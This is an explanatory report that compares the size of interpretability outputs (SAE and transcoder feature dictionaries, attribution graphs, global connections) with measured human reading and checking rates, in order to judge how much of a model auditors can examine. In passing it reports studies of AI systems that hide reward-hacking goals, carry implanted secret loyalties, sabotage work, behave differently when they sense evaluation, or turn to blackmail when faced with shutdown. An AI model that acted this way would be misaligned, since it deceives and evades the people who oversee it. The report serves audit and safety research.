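# Human audit time compared with the size of interpretability explanations

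## What interpretability tools produce and what auditors do with it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output, and its tools produce a great deal for people to read. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in terms of 30 million parts. A trained researcher using the tool usually needed one to two hours to see how the model chose one word after one short prompt, and longer to check the explanation. Auditors have hours or weeks. Whether that is enough to audit a model by looking inside it depends on what the 30 million parts are and how many of them the audit has to cover.

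### Neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position with a set of neurons. A neuron here is a single number that changes with the input. Each neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and this makes a model much harder to read. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

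The common remedy is to train a second, simpler network that re-describes this activity in terms of features. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a step of reasoning. One such network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), takes the activity at one point in the model, a list of numbers x, and computes a much longer list of feature activations, f = g(W(x − b) + c). W is a learned table of weights, b and c are learned offsets, and g typically sets negative values to zero. The SAE then rebuilds x from f as closely as it can. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt x. It also penalises activity in f, so only a small fraction of the features are active at any moment. The full set of features an SAE learns is its feature dictionary.

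SAEs reconstruct a model's activity, whereas transcoders imitate what an MLP does to its input (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A researcher can therefore swap a transcoder in for the MLP and follow the calculation from feature to feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. This leaves researchers with less to read. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. The drawback is that the original model may really do in several steps what the CLT does in one.

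Some researchers doubt that features are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, matches verbs to subjects. A circuit is a set of components like this, together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. With a better method of scoring each component's contribution, the paper's neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features. So the size of an explanation depends partly on the choice of components, and the figure of 30 million is not fixed. But the comparison measured how few neurons could reproduce the behaviour, not how long a person takes to read each one, and a neuron with several functions may take longer than a feature with one.

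### Tracing one prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the sentence, and the output alone doesn't show which. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph. An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are mainly active features, and its edges are the nodes' direct effects on each other and on the output.

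The construction begins by replacing the model's MLPs with CLT features. For an 18-layer research model, the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained matched the model's most likely next token on only half of a varied set of test prompts. For the one prompt under study, they therefore add back the difference between the real activity and the reconstruction, and they fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the result, known as a local replacement model, as identical in behaviour to the original, but only on the given input. Each added difference appears in the graph as an error node, which nobody can interpret. It marks a place where the features fail to capture something the model did.

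With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the source feature's activation times the weight of its connection to the target. The input to any feature is then exactly the sum of the edges that lead into it, so a reader can start at "Austin" and work backwards, tracing the source of each node's activity.

The full graph is still too large to inspect, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. The algorithm adds up each node's influence on the output along every path through the graph and keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the total. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and often leaves hundreds.

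Most of the human work starts here. The researcher opens each feature, reads snippets of text on which it was active, looks at which output tokens it promotes, and writes a label. Then the researcher sorts the features into supernodes, which are groups of features that share a role in the graph and that the reader can treat as one unit. The sorting depends on the prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. Law is irrelevant to this prompt, so the feature is grouped with the other Texas features, but it might belong elsewhere if the question were about state courts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced a similar Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They kept just 42 features after heavy pruning and still had to sort them into groups. They had a language model do this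 because sorting takes people so long.

The finished diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a "Dallas" group that feeds a "Texas" group, and a "capital" group that feeds a "say a capital" group. Both paths lead to "say Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

This finding comes from the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by pushing groups of features below their normal values in the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California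 features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for an intermediate step about the state, but they cover only one token after one prompt.

### What an audit needs

Here, an audit is an investigation by people, with or without AI help, into whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) gives sycophancy and hidden goals as examples of what Anthropic's audits look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the model does not disclose when asked. Unlike the researcher with the Dallas prompt, an auditor in this position has not been told which prompt to trace.

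Interpretability tools give such an auditor three things to read. The dictionary lists what the model can represent, an attribution graph traces how it produced one output, and the global connections between features describe how it works in general. The last case study by Lindsey and colleagues helps distinguish them. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this goal. Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model.

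The dictionary contained a feature for the flaws themselves. It was active on all 100 short test messages when they were formatted as a chat with an assistant, but on only one of the same messages without that format. Auditors want leads like this from a dictionary because they show that the model represents a suspicious concept where it has no obvious relevance. The feature alone does not establish that the model acts on the concept, since a model presumably needs features for deceit just to follow a crime novel. Ruling out suspicious features is even harder, because auditors would have to go through the whole dictionary, and even then the CLT might never have learned the relevant concept.

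A graph connects features to behaviour. The model often ended its poems with a rhyme about the poem, a habit that reward models supposedly favour. The graph for the first word of such a rhyme showed the flaw-related features feeding into it, and inhibiting them cut the probability of the rhyme from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. The same model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, which reward models supposedly also favour. There the flaw-related features contributed a little, but stronger paths ran through ordinary cooking features, perhaps because training had also linked chocolate directly to recipes. An auditor who had traced only the soup recommendation would have seen much weaker evidence of a hidden goal.

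In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe these graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. An audit needs graphs for the prompts on which the bad behaviour would occur, and finding those prompts is most of the problem. A long answer also has many graphs, one for each token.

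An auditor would most like a general account of when the hidden goal controls the model's behavior, including on prompts that no one has tried. Global connections are the nearest thing available. For any two features, Ameisen and colleagues compute a virtual weight from what the earlier feature writes and what the later one reads, without reference to any prompt. The number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size, and many of the weights are meaningless. Millions of features share the same channel through the model, so two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes much of this interference, but it also tends to hide cases in which one feature reliably keeps another inactive, which might matter a good deal to an auditor. The approach worked well on two-digit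 addition, where the researchers could consider only features active on 10,000 known sums. Elsewhere they mostly found global connections hard to understand.

Audits of released models have so far used internal evidence selectively. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how the model's internal representations changed over training, and experiments that inhibit representations of being under evaluation. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, a news report on the same work, suppressing those features made the model mention tests less often and in some cases misbehave more often. A small part of the dictionary may be enough to answer such a specific question. Companies also draw broader conclusions from their audits. Redwood Research, a safety research group, quotes Anthropic's judgement that its model Mythos Preview likely "does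 not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". A claim about unknown propensities rests on what the auditors failed to find, so it depends on how much they examined.

### Coverage

The share that auditors have examined is their coverage:

coverage = (hours × items read per hour) ÷ number of items

An item may be a feature, a graph or a connection. Hours are analyst-hours, meaning hours worked by someone trained to read this kind of output, and a person-year is 2,000 of them. If an analyst read one feature a minute, a rate chosen only for illustration, they would get through 120,000 features in a year, or 1.2 per cent of the 10 million in the hidden-goal study. Lindsey and colleagues found six features among those 10 million that seemed related to reward-model flaws. An analyst reading features at random for a year would have about a 7 per cent chance of finding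 at least one of the six.

Competent auditors don't read at random, and a good ranking can make up for low coverage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave one auditor two hours to judge five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent had produced and scored about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor read some of the highest-scoring ones and classified all five models correctly. However, conversations are easier to read than features, and the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. If a model does hide its behaviour, the scores used to select what a person reads may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. The formula has a further weakness for graphs, because there is no natural limit to the number of prompts one could trace. Coverage then means the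 share of some chosen set of prompts, and the choice of set can matter more than the percentage.

The formula also counts an item as read whether or not the reader understood it. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled addition features when they worked from text examples alone, even though addition is about the easiest subject to study, since researchers can check every feature against every possible sum. They mistook a feature that responds to adding a 6 and a 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. They wondered how much worse such errors must be among features for dozens of subtly different kinds of refusal. Some graphs also lack information the reader needs. When the same team traced a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace the origin of the model's refusal. On a multiple-choice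 question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to option B but did not show how the model knew B was right, because that step lay in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt took the same time, getting one useful graph would take about four times as long as making one graph, not counting any testing in the original model. They also warn that an audit with their present methods could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problems would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

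## Published counts of features, nodes and edges

Coverage depends on how many items there are to read. Published feature totals range from under half a million to more than a billion, and much of that range arises because researchers counted different things. One total may refer to a single dictionary for one layer, and another to hundreds of dictionaries that cover several models and describe the same layers more than once.

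### Feature dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three were trained on the residual stream, which carries information between layers, at the middle of the model, so even the largest describes only one layer. OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4 the same year. The CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features spread over all the model's layers, so it has fewer per layer than the largest Sonnet SAE or the GPT-4 SAE.

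Groups that work on open models have mostly trained many small SAEs instead of one large one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) has over 30 million features in more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. *Llama Scope* (2024) has roughly 21 million features in 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, half with about 32,000 features each and half with about 128,000. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba trained two SAEs for every layer of seven models, and the widths and layers the team lists add up to about 37 million features.

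The biggest release is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, in several widths and sparsity levels, with a second set for the instruction-tuned versions. The widest SAEs have about a million features each. All the variants together have well over a billion, but nobody would read them all, since most are alternative descriptions of the same activity.

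| Dictionary | Published | Features | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest SAE | May 2024 | 34 million | One SAE at the middle layer |
| GPT-4 | June 2024 | 16 million | One SAE |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Over 30 million | More than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 models |
| *Llama Scope* | October 2024 | About 21 million | 256 SAEs for one model |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, largest CLT | March 2025 | 30 million | One CLT across all layers |
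| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Up to about 1 million per SAE, over 1 billion in all | Every variant for five sizes of Gemma 3 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | About 37 million | Two SAEs per layer for seven models |

The largest single dictionary in the table is still the oldest. Google DeepMind also gave the size of Gemma Scope 2 as more than a trillion trained parameters. A parameter is one number in a table of weights, and each feature that an auditor reads is made up of many parameters. In an SAE for Qwen3.5-27B, whose residual stream is a list of 5,120 numbers, each feature takes up more than 10,000 parameters, about half for reading the stream and half for writing to it.

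For an audit of one model, the useful figure is the number of features in one full set of SAEs. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, and a set with one SAE per layer has 5.2 million features. Gemma 3 27B has nearly the same number of parameters and 62 layers, but McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each layer. A set that uses the SAEs with about 262,000 features at each place has 49 million. Gemma 3 27B probably does not contain nine times as much to understand. The totals mainly reflect how wide the researchers made their SAEs and where they put them.

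### Dead and duplicate features

Templeton and colleagues ran their SAEs on a sample of 10 million tokens and classed a feature as dead if it never activated on them. About 2 per cent of the features in the smallest Sonnet dictionary were dead, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which had about 12 million live features. An auditor who skips the dead features in the largest dictionary has nearly two thirds less to read. Newer dictionaries have fewer dead features to skip. The Qwen team added a term to its training objective to keep features from dying, and almost all of its SAEs finished with a negligible number of dead features.

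Skipping dead features might also be a mistake in some audits. A feature that responds to something found once in 100 million tokens has only about a 10 per cent chance of activating in a sample of 10 million, so this test would usually class it as dead. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour could have a feature like that.

Adding up the features of SAEs from different layers counts many concepts more than once, because the residual stream carries information forward. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining features from single-layer SAEs, they kept picking features in different layers that represented roughly the same concept. To avoid these duplicates, they worked through the SAEs from the earliest layer onwards and, for each feature they chose, excluded the later-layer features that most strongly read what it writes. An auditor could use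 a similar procedure to shorten the list of features to read.

But features that look alike may have different effects. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives an example using a prompt that asks for the colour of grass. Two features in similar middle layers were active on the same token. Both responded most strongly to code that mentions green, and both promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red, but suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature feeds into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

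The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions (text examples and promoted words), and improved to 0.355 when it could also see which later features each candidate feeds into. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score is close enough to guessing that I would not trust those descriptions alone to decide which features are redundant.

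The same problem came up with features for desperation, in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Amplifying one desperation feature made it resort to blackmail, but amplifying any of the other candidates did not. An auditor who had kept one feature to represent the group could easily have kept one without this effect.

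### Feature splitting and missing features

The number of features for a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific features in a larger one. The number of live features grew at a similar rate, from about 1 million to 2.7 million to 12 million. Larger dictionaries also add concepts. The two larger ones contain a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, and the researchers found no counterpart for this group in the smallest. An auditor who read only the smallest dictionary might therefore miss some concepts.

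Ameisen and colleagues tested for splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for features active on all twelve, as a true feature for saying "during" would be. Every feature responded to only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the CLTs got larger. Each feature may still represent something real, perhaps a kind of sentence in which "during" tends to come next. But the label "say during" is too broad, and a reader who uses it may expect the feature to be active on prompts where it is not.

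Splitting can also cause what researchers call feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one would otherwise cover. For example, a general feature might cover all US cities except New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who watched a single feature for deception could therefore miss the cases of most interest, because narrower features might cover them instead. Grouping features into supernodes partly fixes this, but only for one prompt at a time.

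Even the largest dictionaries lack features for much of a model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them among the 34 million features. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it, took the five most active features on the last token and had a language model describe them. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. This method could miss a feature with a poor description, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

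They also found a fairly regular relationship between how often a concept occurs and whether it gets a feature. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary with N live features had about a 50 per cent chance of having a feature for a concept that occurs roughly once in N tokens. The largest dictionary, with 12 million live features, would therefore have features for about half of the concepts that occur once in 12 million tokens, and for a smaller share of the rarer ones. A dictionary would need roughly a billion live features to have the same chance for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

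That extrapolation goes well beyond the dictionaries they tested. A missing feature also doesn't mean the information is absent, since features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Sonnet, even at the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet. For an auditor, 34 million is therefore neither an upper limit nor a complete list. Rare concepts, which might include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, are the most likely to be missing.

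### Attribution graphs before and after pruning

An attribution graph needs only the features that are active on one prompt. The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had 88 active features per token on average, out of 10 million, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 out of 30 million.

Even so, the graphs grow quickly with prompt length. At 235 features per token, a prompt of 20 tokens, about one sentence, has about 4,700 active features, which form 11 million pairs. A feature affects only features in later layers and at the same or later positions, so about half of these pairs, more than 5 million, can have an edge. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the number of nodes and roughly quadruples the number of edges.

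*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a different method and reports counts of similar size. It takes one SAE from Gemma Scope for each of a model's 26 layers, 425,984 features in all, and scores their contribution by comparing a prompt with an altered version of it. Only features whose activity differs between the two versions can get a nonzero score. Each example has between 10,700 and 31,100 such features, or up to 7 per cent of the total.

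Pruning makes such graphs readable. The algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues use first drops the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edge strengths, the influence of each node on every other node along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct effects, A² covers paths with one node in between, and so on. The 80 per cent threshold for nodes applies to their total influence on the output. The algorithm then prunes the remaining edges in the same way, with a threshold of 98 per cent. These thresholds have no theoretical basis. The researchers set them by hand to get graphs that they could read without losing the important paths.

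Pruning usually reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though the exact ratios depend on the length of the prompt. Removing nine tenths of the nodes would by itself cut the edges by a factor of around 100, and the second step removes most of the rest. For the 20-token prompt above, these ratios give about 470 nodes and 11,000 edges. This is consistent with the researchers' description of a typical pruned graph as having hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

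In exchange, the graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. The measure here is completeness, the share of the input to each node that comes from features or words in the graph, with the nodes that matter most to the output counting for more. Input from error nodes and from pruned nodes counts as unexplained. For one short prompt, in which the model had to complete the acronym of a fictional "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues give the results at four thresholds:

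| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers completeness by only 0.04, whereas removing 28, from 55 to 27, lowers it by 0.12. The default threshold looks like a sensible compromise for someone who wants the main reason for an output. I am less sure that it suits an audit. In the hidden-goal model, the features for reward-model flaws contributed only a little to the recommendation of chocolate for soup, and a stricter threshold might have removed them from the graph.

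Many of the nodes that survive pruning are uninteresting. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls many SAE features "boring" because they concern syntax or the exact wording of the model's decision and are irrelevant to safety. It also estimates that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. An auditor can dismiss boring features quickly, but usually has to look at them first.

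The researchers tried to reduce the auditor's workload by averaging the model's activity over a whole message before training the SAE. With 100 active features per token, an ordinary SAE gives 50,000 activations for a 500-token answer, while an SAE trained on the averages gives 100. In one test, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, but the top averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

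The shorter list loses detail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick the right message out of ten using its features, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time with ordinary features and 74 per cent with averaged ones. But it preferred the averaged features as an overall description of a message in 77 per cent of comparisons. Averaging may therefore help an auditor decide which conversations to read closely, but it would be a poor way to look for a specific phrase that triggers bad behaviour.

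### What the graphs leave out

Each graph also omits things that an auditor may need, partly because of reconstruction errors, so the node count underestimates the work. On the usual measure, the largest CLT failed to reproduce about 22 per cent of the activity it was meant to imitate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and about 12 per cent in the 18-layer model. The errors can affect a graph more than these figures suggest, because errors at one step feed into the next. On a prompt about patent examiners, a graph from the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80, but only 0.61 of the influence on the output could be traced back to words in the prompt. The rest began at error nodes, which a reader cannot trace any further back.

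Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to a particular earlier word. Suppose a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Even very small models can fill in "Sally", and researchers worked out how some years ago. An attention component finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves out this search and shows only that "Sally" in the prompt led to "Sally" in the output.

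One way to explain an attention pattern is to find pairs of features, one at each of two positions, that together make the model attend from one position to the other. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic has since developed a way to break down attention in its graphs, which partly explains these patterns but also gives the auditor more to read.

Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but a graph of active features leaves them out. Including every inactive feature would add tens of millions of nodes to the graph. The researchers found the relevant ones by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with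 one about an invented Michael Batkin and looking for features that were active on at least one of the two. To choose such a pair, an auditor must already suspect what the model is suppressing. An auditor may be looking for a missing refusal or warning, so this omission seems to me more serious than it sounds in technical terms.

### Global connections

The largest counts of all come from connections that apply across prompts. In a CLT, the virtual weight from feature s to a later feature t is

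V = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) · e

where the vectors d are what s writes at each layer before t reads, and e is the direction that t reads. The dot product measures how far the two overlap. A dictionary with N features has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and nearly all pairs of features in different layers have some weight between them. For the 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, that is about 450 trillion pairs.

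Most of these weights are small, and many are only interference. A space of 5,120 dimensions has at most 5,120 directions at right angles to each other, so millions of features have to overlap, whether or not the model uses the overlap.

To see how common interference is in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from their work on addition, computed all their connections and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Among the pairs with the smallest weights, often fewer than one in ten were ever active together. Even among the top one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. A larger sample would probably show a few more pairs active together, but a weight's size is a poor guide to whether the connection matters.

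The researchers weight connections by joint activity. They multiply each virtual weight by the average product of the two features' activations, then divide by the later feature's average activation. Connections between features that are never active together drop to zero. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights led to features that were unrelated or hard to interpret, and the adjusted ranking brought up far more that made sense. However, some connections with tiny raw weights rise to the top only because the two features are often active together, so the ranking reflects which features occur together in text as much as how the model connects them.

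Global connections have yielded some findings relevant to safety. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, a general group of features for harmful requests receives input from features for many specific kinds of harm. The work on two-digit addition in the 18-layer model dealt with far fewer connections, because the 2,931 features prominent in addition form only 4.3 million pairs, compared with 50 trillion in the full dictionary. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no equivalent of the list of 10,000 sums used to pick out those features, and so no obvious way to choose which few thousand to study.

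## Measured rates of human reading and checking

An auditor who has chosen a few thousand features to study still has to read them. Psychologists have timed readers since the 1890s, and software engineers have measured how fast reviewers can read code before they start to miss faults. Two very large projects, a map of a fruit fly's brain and a computer check of the longest proof in mathematics, provide figures for what organised teams can do.

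### Silent reading

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute (Brysbaert, *How many words do we read per minute?*, 2019). The estimate combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants, and most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute. They read fiction a little faster, at 260, because its words are shorter.

Textbooks had long given a figure of 300. Much of the support for it came from short tests with easy material, and Brysbaert points out that students had scored well below 300 on other tests:

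| Test | What the students did | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman-Cook | Ticked the word that spoils each easy 30-word paragraph, for 1.75 minutes | 309 |
| Nelson-Denny | Read textbook passages and answered questions on them | About 250 |
| Michigan | Same task as Chapman-Cook with college-level paragraphs, for 10 minutes | 212 |
| Minnesota | Same task with longer college-level paragraphs, for 6 minutes | 154 in 1928, 130 in 1978 |

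The slower tests were both longer and harder, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Either way, 238 words per minute is probably too high for technical material.

The reader's purpose may matter too. The psychologist Ronald Carver put reading for a multiple-choice test at 200 words per minute and memorising at 138. Brysbaert found no evidence that speed varies with purpose in this way, except that scanning a text for particular words differs from reading it. Readers cannot go much faster, because the eye stops about four times a second and takes in about seven letters at each stop, which works out at 280 words per minute. Above 1,000 words per minute, readers lose much of the meaning.

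At 238 words per minute, someone who did nothing else would read about 29 million words in a person-year. This limits how much prose a person can read in full, but is a poor guide to how much they can check, because most of these readers only had to follow the text. They were also reading connected prose, where each sentence makes the next easier to understand, whereas the examples for a feature are unrelated snippets.

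### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated a single rate for human performance in general in their December 2024 paper, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They found that people think, perceive and coordinate movement at about 10 bits per second, according to the neuroscience education site BrainFacts (2025). One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

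Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* explains that Zheng, working with Meister, converted earlier measurements of tasks such as typing and playing Tetris into bits, without running new experiments. For example, an advanced typist types 120 words per minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

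The researchers also looked at people who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded, to rule out slow fingers as the cause of the low rates. Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*, describes a competitor who inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, which works out to 11.8 bits per second.

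The measured rate is only accurate to an order of magnitude. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of research on language, gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and also cites an estimate of 18 for text. It reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. That objection matters little here because auditing is highly deliberate work.

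A bigger problem is that the estimate limits how fast people can give answers, while most of the time in an audit goes into reaching them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines the estimate as the uncertainty a person can remove per second about the outcome of a task, given a set of possible actions. Yes-or-no verdicts on all 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku would carry at most 30 million bits, which takes 833 hours at 10 bits per second, but no one could judge ten features a second.

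### Software inspection

Researchers have compared how fast programmers read code during review with how many defects they find. In a blog post on code review, Conley quotes an industrial study in which reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines per hour were better than average at finding defects. When reviewers read more than 450 lines per hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87 per cent of cases.

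CMCrossroads, a site for software professionals, describes what appears to be the same study. It recommends staying below 500 lines per hour and reviewing about 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400, because reviewers find less when they have more code to review. Conley advises stopping after an hour. No one could therefore expect a real reviewer to work at full checking speed for a person-year.

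These figures could be misleading, because simple code is quick to read and probably contains fewer mistakes, so faster reviews would find fewer defects even if speed did no harm. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) controlled for developer ability and other factors, using two sets of records covering 371 and 246 programs. The records came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers review their own work and log every defect. Review speed still made a difference. At 200 lines per hour or less, reviewers caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs.

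*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from these courses, reports a lower figure for designs, with reviews catching 53 per cent of the defects that developers had introduced at the design stage. Even at a careful pace, one reviewer therefore misses roughly a third to a half of the known defects, and some defects are presumably never found.

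If a line of code has about ten words and symbols, 200 lines per hour is about 33 words per minute, a seventh of Brysbaert's rate for plain reading. At that rate, a reviewer would cover 400,000 lines in a person-year. The reviewers in these courses were checking their own programs, so they already knew what the code was supposed to do, whereas an auditor starts without that knowledge.

### Proofreading a fly's brain

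FlyWire is a map of every neuron in the brain of one adult fruit fly. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another. Software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images, but it sometimes merged parts of different cells or split one cell into pieces. Human proofreaders corrected these mistakes by comparing the images with the cell's three-dimensional shape and then separating or joining the pieces.

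The published version took 3,013,513 edits. From timings of 29,135 proofreading tasks, Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated an average of 79 seconds per edit, or 33.1 person-years, using the same 2,000-hour year as the calculations here. That is about 22 edits and just under half an hour per neuron. They call the estimate rough. Each edit took much longer in tasks that needed only a few, perhaps because the proofreader had to look over the whole cell either way. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore averaged one rate for the early work on whole cells and another for the later work on smaller pieces.

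The hemibrain, an earlier map of part of a fly's brain, took 50 person-years and contains around 20,000 largely complete neurons. That is about ten times as much human time per neuron as FlyWire, though the neuron count excludes cells cut off at the edge of the images. The two maps are similarly accurate.

At first, research groups in the FlyWire project proofread the neurons they wanted to study, and more than 200 people contributed over 100 edits each. Professional teams at Princeton and Cambridge, which included staff from two outside companies, then did most of the remaining proofreading. Volunteers from an online brain-mapping game also took part. Before the professionals could edit the real map, they each practised on more than 200 cells on average, and the FlyWire team compared their results with correct reconstructions.

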